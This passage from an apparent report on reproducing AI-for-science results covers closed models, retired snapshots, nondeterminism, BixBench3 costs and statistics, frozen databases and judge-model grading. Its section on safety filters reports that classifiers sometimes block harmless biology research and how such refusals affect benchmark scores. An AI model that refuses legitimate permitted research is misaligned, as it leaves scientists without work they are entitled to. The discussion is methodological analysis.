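The dispute affects the meaning of the score as well as the credit for it. Runs N' Poses sorts its cases by their similarity to structures a model could have trained on, and IsoDDE's most striking result is on the least similar group. If the company had also trained on private structures, some of those cases might not have been new to the model. An outsider would have to know what was in the training data to rule this out.

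Isomorphic Labs' reasons are commercial. The company has deals with Johnson & Johnson, Eli Lilly and Novartis that could be worth billions of pounds, and in May Isomorphic Labs (2026) announced that it had raised another $2.1 billion. Its president, Max Jaderberg, told the reporter that the company had no plans to reveal what the article calls its "secret sauce", and that he hoped the report would "galvanize" other teams. The company published its own report instead of a paper in *Nature*, as the critics of AlphaFold 3 had recommended.

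Commercial secrecy does not explain why the predictions are missing, though. Publishing the predicted structures for the public tests would let anyone recompute the scores, and would probably reveal little about how IsoDDE works. The company could also enter a future round of CASP, where entrants submit predictions, not code. Jaderberg says the company has made other versions of IsoDDE, some for work with its partners, so a score verified in either way for one version would not automatically apply to the version a partner uses.

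### What a model's name leaves open

IsoDDE is an extreme case, because anyone who pays can use most closed models. Researchers usually reach a commercial language model through an application programming interface (API), which lets their program send requests to the company's computers. They report the model's name, but the same name can refer to different systems.

A name like "GPT-4o" covers several dated versions, called snapshots, such as gpt-4o-2024-08-06. *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress* (Dong, Locatelli and colleagues, 2026) searched 74,029 papers on language processing for the models they used and found that only 14% of the mentions of closed models gave an exact snapshot. *Insufficient reporting quality in large language model studies*, a review of 246 radiology papers, found that only 27.6% gave the model version and 35.8% gave the date of access.

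Even a dated snapshot identifies the model only if the company does not change it. OpenAI promises not to make changes that affect a snapshot's outputs, but *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering* (Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues, 2025) notes that nobody has shown how well OpenAI keeps this promise. *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications* (Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues, 2026) warns that a company may also change a model's weights without announcement or redirect requests to another model.

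Companies also retire models. Dong and colleagues found 20,575 papers that used a closed model from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. By June 2026, 71.6% of these papers had used at least one version that its owner had deprecated (marked for withdrawal), and 34.3% had used one that was already shut down. Nobody could rerun 1,348 of the papers (6.6%) at all, because every closed model they used from the three companies had been shut down. The true figures may be higher, because many papers give only a product name such as "ChatGPT", which nobody can match to a retirement date.

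In biomedicine, Wolfrath and colleagues counted 8,931 mentions of specific models in the abstracts of 5,242 papers. For 42% of the mentions, the owner had retired the model by the time of publication or was due to retire it within two years. Peer review alone can take up much of the time a model is available. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.5 was available for only 16 months, and a third of the 172 papers that cite it came out after Anthropic retired it.

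A model's score can also depend on whether it is tested through an API or a chat product. A chat product such as ChatGPT adds instructions that the user does not see, and may add memory or web search. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) compared seven chat products from three companies with the closest matching APIs. It found that API scores were not a reliable guide to the chat products' scores, so a biologist cannot assume that a chat product will do as well as the API did on a benchmark. The comparison could not isolate the cause, because the companies do not generally reveal which version of a model produced a given reply.

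Publishing a model's weights does not remove this problem if another company runs the model, because that company may use lower numerical precision. *Token Arena* (2026) tested 19 services that offered the same open model, gpt-oss-120B, on problems from a mathematics competition. Scores ranged from 41.5% to 51.0%, a gap the paper attributes to lower precision at some services. *DiFR* (2025) sent 2,000 prompts to each of five services running Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, and compared the replies with those of a trusted copy. One service was close to its advertised configuration, and three others diverged more. This divergence is evidence that their set-ups were different, but they were not necessarily worse.

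Some researchers do not know which provider answered their requests. *BixBench3* (Koch, 2026), which tests agents on biological data, accessed the model GLM 5.2 through OpenRouter, a service that spreads requests over several companies. Koch reports that this inflated the measured cost, because one company could not reuse text that another had already processed. The model's score of 0.46 also comes from a mix of services that nobody can reproduce exactly.

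### Refusals by safety filters

Anthropic and OpenAI block some biology and chemistry requests that could help someone make a weapon. Smaller models called classifiers usually do the blocking, and they sometimes block harmless research. A tester then has to decide how to score a blocked question.

Vals AI's *BioMysteryBench* (2026), a leaderboard run by a testing company, counts refusals as failures. Anthropic developed the benchmark, which removes labels from real biological data and asks an agent to work out facts such as where a sample came from. On 5 November 2026, Claude Sonnet 5.5 led with 81.11%, ahead of GPT-6.1 Sol with 79.63%. The published error counts imply 270 attempts per model, or 90 tasks run three times, so the lead amounts to four attempts. Filters could account for that gap if they wrongly blocked four attempts by GPT-6.1 Sol that would otherwise have succeeded.

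Counting refusals as failures makes sense for a biologist choosing a tool, since a blocked request is no help. But it can understate what the model can do, which matters for claims about scientific ability or risk. Excluding refused tasks would score each model on a different set of tasks, possibly without the hardest ones. Testers can avoid this choice by publishing the number of refusals beside the score. Vals AI separates refusals from wrong answers in its analysis of failures. Measuring ability itself would require the model's developer to let a vetted tester run it with the filters off.

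Filters also complicate reruns. If a company tightens its classifier between two tests, the score may fall even though the model's weights have not changed, and a version identifier that covers only the model would not show why.

### Identical requests, different answers

A model's answers can vary even when the version, the provider and the filters stay the same. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) repeated identical requests at temperature 0, the setting meant to remove randomness. The closed model gpt-4o-mini produced distinct outputs in about 24% of runs, and the open model llama3.1-8b did so in about 9%. At temperature 0.7, almost every run produced a new text.

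Different wording does not always mean a different answer. The gpt-4o-mini outputs at temperature 0 still had an average word overlap of 0.89, where 1 means the same set of words. Total scores can also be steadier than individual answers. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) gave the same task three times to GPT-5, which does not let users set a temperature. GPT-5 was right about 96% of the time in every run, yet the number of valid answers changed between runs for 10 of the 43 items. One run might be enough to estimate GPT-5's average on that task, but it would be a poor guide to any single item, which is often what a discovery claim concerns.

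Long chains of reasoning increase the variation because an early difference can grow. *M-GATE* (2026), a language benchmark, cites evidence that repeated runs at fixed settings can shift accuracy by a few percentage points, especially for reasoning models. It advises against ranking models that differ by less than five points.

Angermeir and colleagues carried out the most direct audit of whether studies with commercial models can be reproduced. They collected 85 papers from two 2024 software engineering conferences, of which 69 used OpenAI models. Only 18 of those 69 seemed to come with complete code and data, and 13 of the 18 turned out to be unfit for a rerun. The researchers ran each of the other five several times and checked whether the published figures fell within the 95% interval of the new results. None of the five reproduced fully, though two did in part.

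Dong and colleagues cite this audit as evidence that none of 85 studies could be fully reproduced, but the researchers tried to rerun only five. No successes in five attempts is compatible with a true success rate as high as 45%. The audit is better evidence of missing materials, since most of the papers dropped out because their code or data were absent or incomplete. Their authors could have prevented this regardless of what OpenAI did. For the remaining five, the researchers could not fully separate the effects of model changes from those of faults in the packages.

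### What a developer can provide without the weights

A company that keeps its weights secret can still give outsiders a good deal to check, including every item below.

| Requirement | What it establishes | What outsiders still have to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Dated version identifier | Which release the tester requested | That the provider served that release unchanged |
| Settings, including the full prompts | How to send the same request again | That no hidden instructions or filters affected the answer |
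| Harness code | Which tools, files and limits the agent had | That this code produced the published score |
| Full transcripts | What the system answered, and whether the grader marked it correctly | That the named model wrote them, and that nobody left out worse runs |
| Training cut-off | Which test items are too recent to have been in the training data | That the date is right, and that no earlier source contained the answers |
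| Declared exposure to the test data | Whether the developer had the answers or found test items in its training data | That the developer searched thoroughly and reported honestly |
| Access for reviewers | How the system performs on inputs that reviewers choose | That reviewers received the version described in the paper |
| Evaluation by a third party | A score that the developer did not calculate | That the evaluator is independent, and that the company supplied its usual model |
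| Preservation of retired models | That a later rerun is technically possible | That the company will allow it, and that the saved copy is the original |

The first four are the easiest to supply, and academics who use someone else's model can supply them too. Dong and colleagues would add how researchers accessed the model, its planned retirement date, the cost, and a plan for what happens after retirement. The plan could be to release the raw outputs, to name an open model as a substitute and report its score, or to admit that nobody will be able to repeat the experiment exactly. A substitute can show that a finding does not depend on one company's model, but it cannot confirm the closed model's score.

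A training cut-off date is useful only if it belongs to the exact model tested. *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3* used a model trained on structures released before 30 September 2021 for most of its analyses, but a separately trained version with a cut-off two years earlier for PoseBusters. The model with the later cut-off could have been trained on some of the PoseBusters answers, so testing it on that benchmark might give a better score than the published one. For some tests, the paper also excluded proteins whose sequences were more than 40% identical to one in the training data.

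Reviewers could have tested AlphaFold 3's central claim if *Nature* had obtained temporary access to a version that accepted any molecule. The journal would have needed to manage the account itself, since the company might have guessed who the reviewers were from their requests. Such access gives readers stronger assurance than pseudocode, but it lasts only as long as the review.

*PRIME 2.0*, a checklist for AI in heart imaging, recommends that developers offer independent testing where they cannot disclose everything. To test a closed model, unlike a downloaded one, a third-party evaluator has to send the questions to the company's computers. Unless the company agrees not to keep them, a held-out test set is no longer secret after its first use. Alternatively, the company could install the model on the evaluator's machines, under supervision and without giving the evaluator the right to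 copy it.

That arrangement would also make it possible to check the model's identity. *DiFR* compares a service's outputs with those of a trusted copy, and for a closed model, only someone with the weights can do this. The company could also publish a hash of the weights file when it announces a result. If it later let an inspector recompute the hash, the inspector could confirm that the preserved model was the one tested, without the company publishing anything about the contents of the weights.

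### Whether science needs open weights

Some researchers consider these substitutes inadequate. Researchers who download a model can study how it works, and nobody can withdraw it, change it remotely or limit the inputs. AlQuraishi told GEN that outside studies of where AlphaFold 2 succeeds and fails had been very valuable for understanding what such systems learn. He said that the same research on AlphaFold 3 would be impossible until DeepMind released the weights or somebody reproduced its results.

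His own group's research on AlphaFold 2 suggests that even access to the weights may not be enough. Using OpenFold, a version they could train themselves, the researchers found that a model trained only on proteins made of spiral sections could still predict the rough shape of flat ones. Wankowicz, however, concludes from the rebuilding of AlphaFold 2 that it relies on memorized similar structures. To settle such a disagreement, researchers need the training code and data so that they can retrain the system on chosen data. Many language models with public weights come with neither. The largest ones also need expensive computers, so many laboratories have to rent access from the same kinds of provider that gave different scores for gpt-oss-120B.

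The case for supervised access is that testers can use it to answer the narrower question of how well a system performs. Elofsson measured AlphaFold 3 on blind targets through a server he did not control, and CASP had established AlphaFold 2's accuracy months before its code was released. Both results count as science, though neither depended on open weights. Some results can be checked without any access to the model, such as the proofs from OpenAI's unreleased mathematics model. Requiring open weights would also probably lead companies like Isomorphic Labs to publish less.

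But supervised access is enough only if the tester can choose the inputs, use the version in the claim and publish an unfavourable result. The AlphaFold 3 server restricted the inputs, so the claim about drugs went untested in CASP. Access also has to last, because a company can grant every request for a year and then retire the model, as the papers on Claude Sonnet 3.5 illustrate. On present evidence, supervised access can support a claim about accuracy, but a claim about how a model works, or a method that others will build on, requires access to at least the weights.

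Most scientists who use a closed model use it as an instrument, for instance to extract diagnoses from medical records, and make no claims about the model itself. Wolfrath and colleagues advise them to prefer open models when results must stay reproducible for a long time, as in clinical guidelines, and to archive the weights with the paper. If a closed model does the job better, researchers can use it and run the same analysis on an open model as well. If both give the same finding, others can still test it after the closed model is retired. If only the closed model does, the paper should give that model's retirement date so that readers who doubt the result know how long they have to check it.

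## Releasing large or restricted data and paying for repeat runs

An outsider with full access to a model still needs the benchmark's data and enough money to run the test. Both are harder to get when each task is as large as a real research project. BixBench3, which Edison Scientific released in August 2026, is a good worked example because its data are public and Koch reports the costs in detail.

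### Twenty studies as a benchmark

BixBench3 tests whether AI agents can repeat the computational part of 20 published biology studies. For each study, the agent receives the raw data, the research question and instructions on which methods to use. It must produce 4 to 14 data files, such as a table of gene activity or a list of the genes that a mutation affects. A program then compares the agent's files, 138 across all the studies, with the ones the original researchers published. Each study's raw data take up between 7 and 241 gigabytes, with an average of 67.

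Many of the files depend on earlier ones. In one task, on worms that lack a gene called *tcer-1*, the agent starts with two sets of sequencing data: messenger RNA, which carries the instructions for making proteins, and small RNAs, which can silence genes. It counts the molecules in each set, works out which ones changed in the mutant worms, and combines the two results to find genes whose small RNAs fell while their messenger RNA rose. Koch shows these steps as a dependency graph, with arrows from the raw data to the first files and from those to later ones. Across the benchmark, 56 files come straight from the raw data, 44 need a second step, and 38 need three or more.

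An agent that mixes up two strains of worm at the start can get most of the 14 files in this task wrong. The 138 files are therefore much weaker evidence than 138 independent tests, and it is safer to treat BixBench3 as a sample of 20 studies. Long chains seem harder. The 13 models in the August paper matched 24% of the files that need three or more steps, compared with 30% of the first-step files. But they matched 44% of the second-step files, so the number of steps is only part of the explanation.

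### Grading files by program

The program uses up to four measures, depending on the type of file. For a list of genes, it calculates an F1 score, which falls when the agent misses genes or adds extra ones. If the published list has 100 genes and the agent names 100, of which 80 are right, the F1 score is 0.8. For numbers, the program uses a measure of agreement that also penalises errors of scale. An agent that doubled every value would have a perfect ordinary correlation with the published table but would get a lower score on this measure. The other two measures compare category labels and positions on the genome.

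The program multiplies the measures that apply to a file and passes the file if the result is at least 0.8. A table with three measures passes if it scores about 0.93 on each, but fails if it scores 0.9 on each, because 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 is only 0.73. An agent's score for a task is the share of the task's files that pass, and its overall score is the average over the 20 tasks.

With this method, anyone can run the grading program on the same files and get the same marks, at almost no cost. The marks also had a rank correlation of 0.76 with ratings by specialist biologists, who judged how well 25 files preserved the meaning of the published ones.

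The pass mark is less convincing. Koch chose 0.8 because it was the average score of the files that the specialists considered acceptable. Unless those files all scored exactly 0.8, some scored lower and would fail the test. All 25 files also came from one model, GLM 5.2.

Strict matching can also lower a model's score sharply for a small formatting error. Claude Opus 5 came seventh with a score of 0.406, largely because it broke the format rules in three of the 20 tasks. In one, it replaced column names such as "col0_tpm" with its own labels, and the program treated the columns as missing. Without those three tasks, Claude Opus 5 would have come second with 0.455, just behind GPT-5.6 Sol with 0.458.

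The penalty is defensible because most other models followed the format and a wrong column name could break an automated pipeline. But a biologist could fix the labels in a minute, and would want to know whether a low score came from the labels or from errors in the biology. Benchmark designers could give agents a program that checks the format before they submit, or report format errors separately. A judge model would probably recognise the relabelled columns, but its grades would be harder to repeat.

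The largest drawback of strict matching is that the agent has to use the original researchers' methods, because a different but valid analysis could produce a different file and fail. BixBench3 therefore measures how well an agent carries out a plan, and Koch says it does not test whether an agent can choose a good question or method. The benchmark also counts any errors in the published files as correct answers.

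### The cost of running it

Twenty studies at 67 GB each total about 1.3 terabytes (TB), which fits on an ordinary 2 TB drive and takes about 30 hours to download at 100 megabits per second. This size is inconvenient for most universities but not a serious barrier.

Running the agents is more expensive. The average run took 6.8 hours, processed 102 million tokens (the fragments of text that language models read and write) and cost $43. The longest runs used the full 24 hours allowed, and the most expensive cost $525. Koch ran each of the 13 models once on each task:

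13 models × 20 tasks × $43 = $11,180

Five runs per task would have cost $55,900. These figures cover only the companies' token charges. The 260 runs also used about 1,770 hours on a rented machine with 32 virtual processors.

The cost of repeat runs depends heavily on the model. On Koch's leaderboard of 16 October, GPT-6 Luna cost an average of $1.18 per task and Gemini 3.1 Pro $129.14. Five runs on all 20 tasks would therefore cost $118 with GPT-6 Luna and almost $13,000 with Gemini 3.1 Pro. GPT-6 Luna also had the higher score (0.369 against 0.248). An outsider who doubts one result can often check it for far less than the whole study cost.

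### Comparing 0.48 with 0.47

GPT-5.6 Sol led the August results with 0.48, and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 came second with 0.47. To find out whether this difference means anything, a reader needs to know how much each model's score varied between tasks. Koch plots the task scores in a chart but does not print them. Suppose their standard deviation, a measure of spread, is 0.3, which is plausible for scores between 0 and 1. The standard error of each average is then

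0.3 / √20 = 0.067

This is roughly how far the average would typically have moved if Koch had drawn 20 other studies of the same kind. If the two models' scores were independent, the standard error of the difference between them would be 0.095, and the 95% margin would be about 0.19 either way, which is much larger than a difference of 0.01.

That calculation is too pessimistic, because both models attempted the same studies. A paired comparison subtracts one model's score from the other's on each study and averages the differences. If a study is hard for both models, its difficulty mostly cancels out. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compares this to an exam. A 10-point lead over another student is better evidence of ability if both took the same exam than if they took exams from different years.

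The benefit depends on how strongly the models' scores are correlated. Koch reports rank correlations between pairs of models from −0.27 to 0.99. A correlation of 0.5 would shrink the 95% margin from 0.19 to 0.13, and a correlation of 0.9 would shrink it to about 0.06. A difference of 0.01 would be statistically significant only if the correlation were above 0.997, which is higher than any Koch reports. On these assumptions, the scores of GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 are statistically indistinguishable.

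The same is true of much of the current leaderboard. By October, Gemini 4 Argon had taken first place with 0.523, but the top ten models were within 0.063 of each other. If Edison Scientific published a table of each model's 20 task scores, anyone could do the paired comparison for any two models without running an agent or downloading raw data.

### More runs or more tasks

A model's score on one task also varies from run to run, because identical requests can produce different answers. Koch's 260 runs included no repeats, so they don't measure this variation. Edison Scientific's *Benchmarks*, an index of the company's tests, lists 20 runs for the 20 models now on the leaderboard, which suggests the newer models also had one pass each.

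Repeat runs also varied widely in other tests of scientific agents. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026) gave agents four tasks in astrophysics and genomics, such as using images to estimate how far away galaxies are. They ran 432 combinations of instructions, time limits and models five times each on every task. In 42% of cases, the agent finished in some of the five runs but not in others. Wiedmann and colleagues conclude that a reliable comparison needs about five runs. Their time limits were only 5 to 20 minutes. An agent with 24 hours might finish more consistently, but a longer task also gives it more opportunities to go wrong.

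Extra runs and extra tasks reduce different kinds of error. Wang separates prediction noise, which comes from a model giving different answers to the same question, from data noise, which comes from the choice of questions. In a paired comparison, the two combine as follows:

variance of the average difference = (data variance + prediction variance / runs per task) / number of tasks

Adding tasks reduces both kinds of noise, while adding runs reduces only the prediction noise. Suppose the true difference between two models varies from task to task with a standard deviation of 0.2, and each model's score on a task varies from run to run with the same standard deviation. The table uses BixBench3's averages of 67 GB per task and $43 per run.

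| Design | Standard error of the difference | Data | Cost for two models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 tasks, one run each | 0.077 | 1.3 TB | $1,720 |
| 20 tasks, five runs each | 0.053 | 1.3 TB | $8,600 |
| 100 tasks, one run each | 0.035 | 6.7 TB | $8,600 |
| 100 tasks, five runs each | 0.024 | 6.7 TB | $43,000 |

For the same $8,600, running 100 tasks once gives a more precise comparison than running 20 tasks five times, but somebody has to build the extra 80 tasks. Building tasks for BixBench3 meant finding studies with public raw data and at least four usable result files, writing instructions, and running models on each task to find faults. Repeats are much easier because the tester only has to start the agent again. They also show how reliable an agent is, which matters to a scientist who plans to run it once.

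Wang found that prediction noise was usually larger than data noise in paired comparisons of language models, so repeat runs can help a great deal. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, a typical pair of models must score about 11 percentage points apart to differ significantly in an unpaired test with one run each. Pairing and averaging over many runs together reduce the required difference to 2 to 4 points. But Wang's examples are mostly from programming and mathematics, and 20 biology studies may differ from one another more than 164 short programming problems do.

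Testers should not count repeats as extra tasks, because rerunning a task does not show how an agent would perform on a different one. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a test in which one agent set-up led another by 0.054 after a single run on five tasks. It led by 0.300 on one task, so if the overall lead is a simple average, the other four tasks together slightly favoured the losing set-up. The author then ran each task three times, but averaged the repeats and still counted only five observations.

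Smaller differences take many more runs to detect. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) calculates that an 80% chance of detecting a two-percentage-point gain requires about 9 runs per agent, and a one-point gain requires 36. Those figures assume an agent's overall score varies by 1.5 points between runs. With only 20 tasks and the run-to-run variation assumed above, the score would vary by about 4.5 points, and detecting a one-point gain would take more than 300 runs of the whole benchmark per agent. For GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, that would cost about $310,000, and the result would apply only to these 20 studies. Someone choosing between the two models doesn't need that much precision, especially since Kimi K3 costs less than half as much per task.

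A sensible plan is to run every model once, treat close scores as ties, and pay for repeats only where the result affects a claim. Running GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 five times each on all 20 tasks would cost about $4,900. Testers can also plan the same number of repeats for every model from the start. Terminal-Bench, which tests agents on computer tasks, ran each model three times on each of the 70 tasks in its science benchmark.

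### Why live databases need freezing

Repeat runs are comparable only if the agents work on the same data. Many biology projects start with a search of a public database, which changes as researchers add, correct and withdraw records. The search can also go wrong in ways that are hard to notice.

Luebbert (2026) describes a test of this step in *Paving the way for agents in biology*, a post on Anthropic's website. Researchers asked agents to search NCBI Virus, a US government portal for viral genetic sequences. One request was for Ebola sequences from people in Africa, collected between 1 January and 20 June 2014, with limits on length and quality. The correct number was 266, but Claude Sonnet 4 found 106, then 15, then 5 when given the same request three times.

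The researchers then used each set to estimate when the viruses in the outbreak last shared a common ancestor, which indicates when the outbreak began. A set they retrieved by hand gave January 2014, in line with earlier studies. One of Claude Sonnet 4's sets gave 1922, which is obviously wrong. The set of 106 gave April 2014. That set had no sequences from Guinea, but a scientist who saw only the date would have little reason to doubt it.

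Luebbert blames such errors on incomplete downloads and badly applied filters, and does not suggest that the database changed between the three runs. The test is therefore direct evidence that agents retrieve data inconsistently, but it supports freezing databases only indirectly. Organisers of a benchmark on analysing Ebola sequences can prevent both inconsistent retrieval and database changes from affecting results by giving every agent the same file of 266 sequences.

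If a benchmark tests the search itself, the organisers have to freeze the database being searched. *Deterministic access to global viral sequence data enables robust agentic scientific discovery* (Nasri, Gurev and colleagues, 2026), the preprint behind the post, defines a search as reproducible if a query *q* on a fixed database state *D* always returns the same complete set of records, *R*(*q*, *D*). An outsider who knows the query but not the database state cannot tell whether a different result is an error.

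Nasri and colleagues wrote 120 queries about 40 pathogens and ran each three times on six AI systems. All but three of the queries have a latest release date, so records released afterwards do not change the answer. This is a simple way to approximate a frozen database, but curators can still correct or remove older records. Saving a copy of the relevant records would avoid this problem.

A live service can also fail during the test. When Nasri and colleagues sent the 120 queries to the database's standard interfaces every hour for a day, the success rate fluctuated. To limit the effect of such failures on the comparison of AI systems, they repeated or excluded runs that ended in errors and excluded runs without a readable answer. GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy, 91.3%, but on only 344 of its 360 runs. Counting the other 16 as wrong would lower its accuracy to about 87%.

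The researchers' solution is a program called *gget virus*, which runs the search and applies the filters the same way each time. With it, all six systems reached at least 90.0% accuracy, and Claude Sonnet 4 rose from 16.9% to 92.8%. The program also records the search settings, its own version and any failed requests. Benchmark organisers could use a program like this to build a snapshot and publish the record alongside it. In one example, *gget virus* cut the download from 284 GB to 3.8 GB by filtering before downloading the sequences.

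Repeating this study would take a large budget, because testing six systems with and without the program took 4,320 runs. Anthropic and OpenAI, which both had models in the test, supplied the tokens, according to the Hasso Plattner Institute, where the lead researcher works. An outside group that wants to repeat the study may have to ask the same companies for help.

### Packaging a benchmark for release

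A snapshot is useful only if other people can find it, confirm that they have the right files and run the test on it. A full release would have eight parts:

1. **A frozen snapshot.** This contains the exact input files and the answer key. Links to the original papers are not enough. Sixteen of the 20 papers behind BixBench3 are preprints, which their authors can revise.
2. **A file list with checksums.** Checksums work like the hashes that organisers use to commit to hidden answers. Here they let users detect a damaged download or a file that somebody has changed.
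3. **A permanent identifier.** A digital object identifier (DOI), for example, keeps leading to the same record if a website moves. Each corrected version of the data needs its own, so that a paper can state which one it used.
4. **A licence.** It should state whether users may copy and change the data, and whether they may send them to a commercial AI service. A benchmark built from 20 studies may have to respect 20 sets of terms.
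5. **The processing code.** Outsiders need the code that turned the original data into tasks, as well as the grading program. Without it, they cannot tell whether a strange answer comes from the original study or from the benchmark.
6. **A container.** This is a package that holds the operating system and software for the test, so that it runs in the same way on different computers.
7. **Hardware and time limits.** BixBench3 gave each agent 32 virtual processors, 128 GB of memory, no graphics processor and 24 hours. A rerun on a smaller machine could fail for lack of time even if the model were just as capable.
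8. **A small subset.** Users can run it first to check that everything works before they pay for the full test.

BixBench3 comes close to this in several respects. Koch has released the code and data, and the agents run in a container. The worm task includes the exact version of the reference genome and names the versions of several programs. But it specifies the "default settings" of another program, tinyRNA, without giving a version, and a future release could have different defaults. The agents also install software from the internet during the test, so an agent that runs the same task in two years may get newer versions unless the organisers save copies of the packages.

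The time limit can affect models differently. Wiedmann and colleagues found that extra time helped only when an agent had enough information, or a capable enough model, to use it, so a ranking at 24 hours may not hold at six. In BixBench3, models scored 0.10 on studies with more than 100 GB of data and 0.37 on those with less than 50 GB. Part of this gap could come from the limits on time and computing power, although Koch chose only studies that seemed feasible within them.

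A small subset is especially important for groups without large computers. In *AI Benchmark Democratization and Carpentry*, von Laszewski, Brewer and colleagues (2025) point out that much AI research takes place on campus machines and recommend offering benchmarks at several scales. The smallest BixBench3 study, at 7 GB, would be enough to test the installation, but it would not give a fair estimate of the full score because models do better on small datasets.

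Organisers could also save money by using the dependency graph to start an agent at a later step, giving it the published table of gene counts instead of the raw data. The table is a much smaller file, and the agent could not carry mistakes from the earlier steps into the later ones. This would be a different test, since processing the raw data is part of the job, but it would show whether an agent fails in the later analysis or in the steps before it.

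Developers should also release the files their agents produced. An outsider could then rerun the grading program on all the BixBench3 results without needing the 1.3 TB of raw data or paying the $11,180 in model charges.

### Data that cannot be released

Koch included a study in BixBench3 only if its raw data was public. This makes the benchmark easier to reproduce, but it leaves out research that depends on private data. Hospitals have to protect patients' privacy, and a genome can identify a person even without a name. Some data on dangerous pathogens could help someone cause harm. Companies may not want competitors to see the results of expensive experiments.

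Organisers can still let outsiders check some of the work.

| Arrangement | What an outsider can do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Gated download | Rerun everything after the owner grants access | The owner cannot take back a copy |
| Secure environment | Send code to the data and receive checked results | It is slow to set up, and a closed model may not be able to run there |
| Synthetic substitute | Run the full procedure on artificial data | The score may not hold for real data |
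| Audited summary | Read results that an independent auditor has checked | Readers have to trust the auditor |

Access controls on a download range from a form to a committee that reviews each applicant. Koch's are among the lightest, since users only have to log in and share their contact details. That is enough for data that were already public, and it lets the organisers know who has a copy. The owner of patient records would normally want a signed agreement on how the applicant will store and use them. The agreement also has to cover AI services, because an agent that uses a closed model through an API sends whatever it reads to the model's provider.

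A secure environment lets researchers test programs on restricted data without receiving a copy. A researcher submits a program, and staff run it on the data and return only the results they approve. Some of the DREAM Challenges work this way. The approach suits specialised predictors, which can run without an internet connection.

General agents are harder to run in a secure environment. BixBench3's agents download software as they work, and most of the models run on their owners' computers. A secure version would need a local store of software packages, and either a model with public weights or a company willing to install its closed model inside the environment. The organisers could instead allow connections to a short list of approved sites, as Nasri and colleagues did when their agents ran code. But if the model runs outside the environment, the list has to include its owner, and data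 still leave when the agent sends them to the model.

Transcripts are also hard to release, because an agent that analyses patient records may copy parts of them into its notes. Staff would have to review the transcripts first, and at 102 million tokens per run, nobody could read them all. A practical compromise is to publish the agent's code and final scores, and let an auditor read a sample of the transcripts inside the environment.

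Synthetic data avoid these difficulties because anyone can have them. In *Agentic systems are adept at solving well-scoped, verifiable problems in computational biology*, Nair, Gunsalus and colleagues (2026) built CompBioBench, a benchmark of 100 tasks, partly from artificial or modified data. They did this to obtain clear answers, not to protect privacy. The tasks are also much shorter than those in BixBench3, taking models an average of 11 to 18 minutes according to Koch, so repeat runs should cost far less.

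Synthetic data contain only the patterns that their makers put in or managed to copy. Data that follow real patient records very closely may also reveal information about the patients, a difficulty in the 2025 challenge on synthetic gene-expression data. Synthetic data are therefore most useful when released publicly so that outsiders can find faults in the code and the grading program before the organisers run the same package on the real data.

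If outside researchers may not use the data at all, an independent auditor can examine them and publish a summary. The auditor should report each system's score on every task, the number of failed and excluded runs, and how the owner chose the tasks. With the task scores, readers could do a paired comparison and calculate its uncertainty, which an average score alone would not allow. They would still have to trust the auditor that the scores were right.

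The best arrangement depends on why the data are restricted. Patient data suit a secure environment, because the main risk is that someone identifies a person, and staff can check the results for identifying details before releasing them. A patient's genome stays sensitive for life, so waiting to release it doesn't remove that risk. A company could also use a secure environment, or it could pay for an audit and release the data after filing its patents, since commercial secrecy often has an end date.

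Data that pose a biosecurity risk are harder to release, because removing names does not make a dangerous sequence safe, and one leaked copy can be enough to cause harm. Organisers could sometimes test the same skill on a harmless relative of the pathogen. The danger may also come from the tool rather than from any single record. Nasri and colleagues note that *gget virus* provides only data that are already public, but that automation could increase the risks of existing databases. Separately, they share their full list of 120 queries only on request, because future models might train on it. An organiser who restricts data should state which of these reasons applies, so that outsiders can judge whether a less restrictive arrangement would have been enough.

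## Grading by another AI model

A program can grade BixBench3 because every file an agent produces has a published counterpart. Answers to many scientific questions have no such counterpart. If a biologist asks whether a mouse study justifies developing a drug, two good answers may be worded very differently, and a program that compares text cannot distinguish a good answer from a bad one. Benchmark designers therefore have specialists write a rubric for each task, and often use a judge model to apply it.

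The main reason to use a model as the grader is to save labour. OpenAI's LifeSciBench has 750 life-science tasks with 19,020 criteria, an average of 25 per task. OpenAI tested five models, so grading one answer per task from each model requires 95,100 verdicts. At one minute per verdict, a specialist would need about 1,585 hours.

### From an answer to a score

One task printed by Liu, Ho and colleagues, in *LifeSciBench*, concerns a possible Alzheimer's drug, an antibody that blocks PILRA, a protein on immune cells. Researchers had put human brain immune cells into mice without a normal immune system, and blocking PILRA reduced inflammation in the mice's brains. The task asks whether this is enough evidence from living animals to support the drug. Grading an answer with a judge model usually takes five steps:

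1. The tested model reads the task and writes an answer.
2. The testing software sends the judge model a prompt with the task, the answer, the criteria and instructions for applying them.
3. The judge decides whether the answer meets each criterion.
4. A program adds up the points for the criteria met and divides by the points available.
5. The answer passes if its score reaches the pass mark, which is 70% in LifeSciBench.

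The rubric for the PILRA task has 11 criteria worth 72 points. Correctly concluding that the study is not sufficient earns only 5. An answer earns 9 for explaining that the study cannot show whether any dose would be both safe and effective, and another 9 for pointing out that PILRA also restrains inflammation outside the brain. A bare "no" would score 7%, while an answer that gave every reason but never stated the conclusion would score 93% and pass. OpenAI's *Introducing LifeSciBench* (2026) defends this emphasis on reasoning by arguing that an answer can reach the right conclusion and still overlook a serious limitation of the experiment.

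A rubric makes grading more consistent, but it also builds in its writer's preferences. In a task on DNA methylation, 10 of the 68 points go to answers that recommend one named method for filtering out unreliable measurements. A specialist who recommended another valid method instead would lose those points even if the judge applied the rubric perfectly.

Rubrics can also reward length. Another task is to name the one or two most promising targeted therapies for a patient with cervical cancer. The published part of its rubric gives 3 points for each of five possible drug targets and deducts none for naming too many. An answer that lists all five can therefore score higher than one that follows the instruction. Replacing the judge would not solve this, because the advantage comes from the rubric.

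### What OpenAI discloses about its grader

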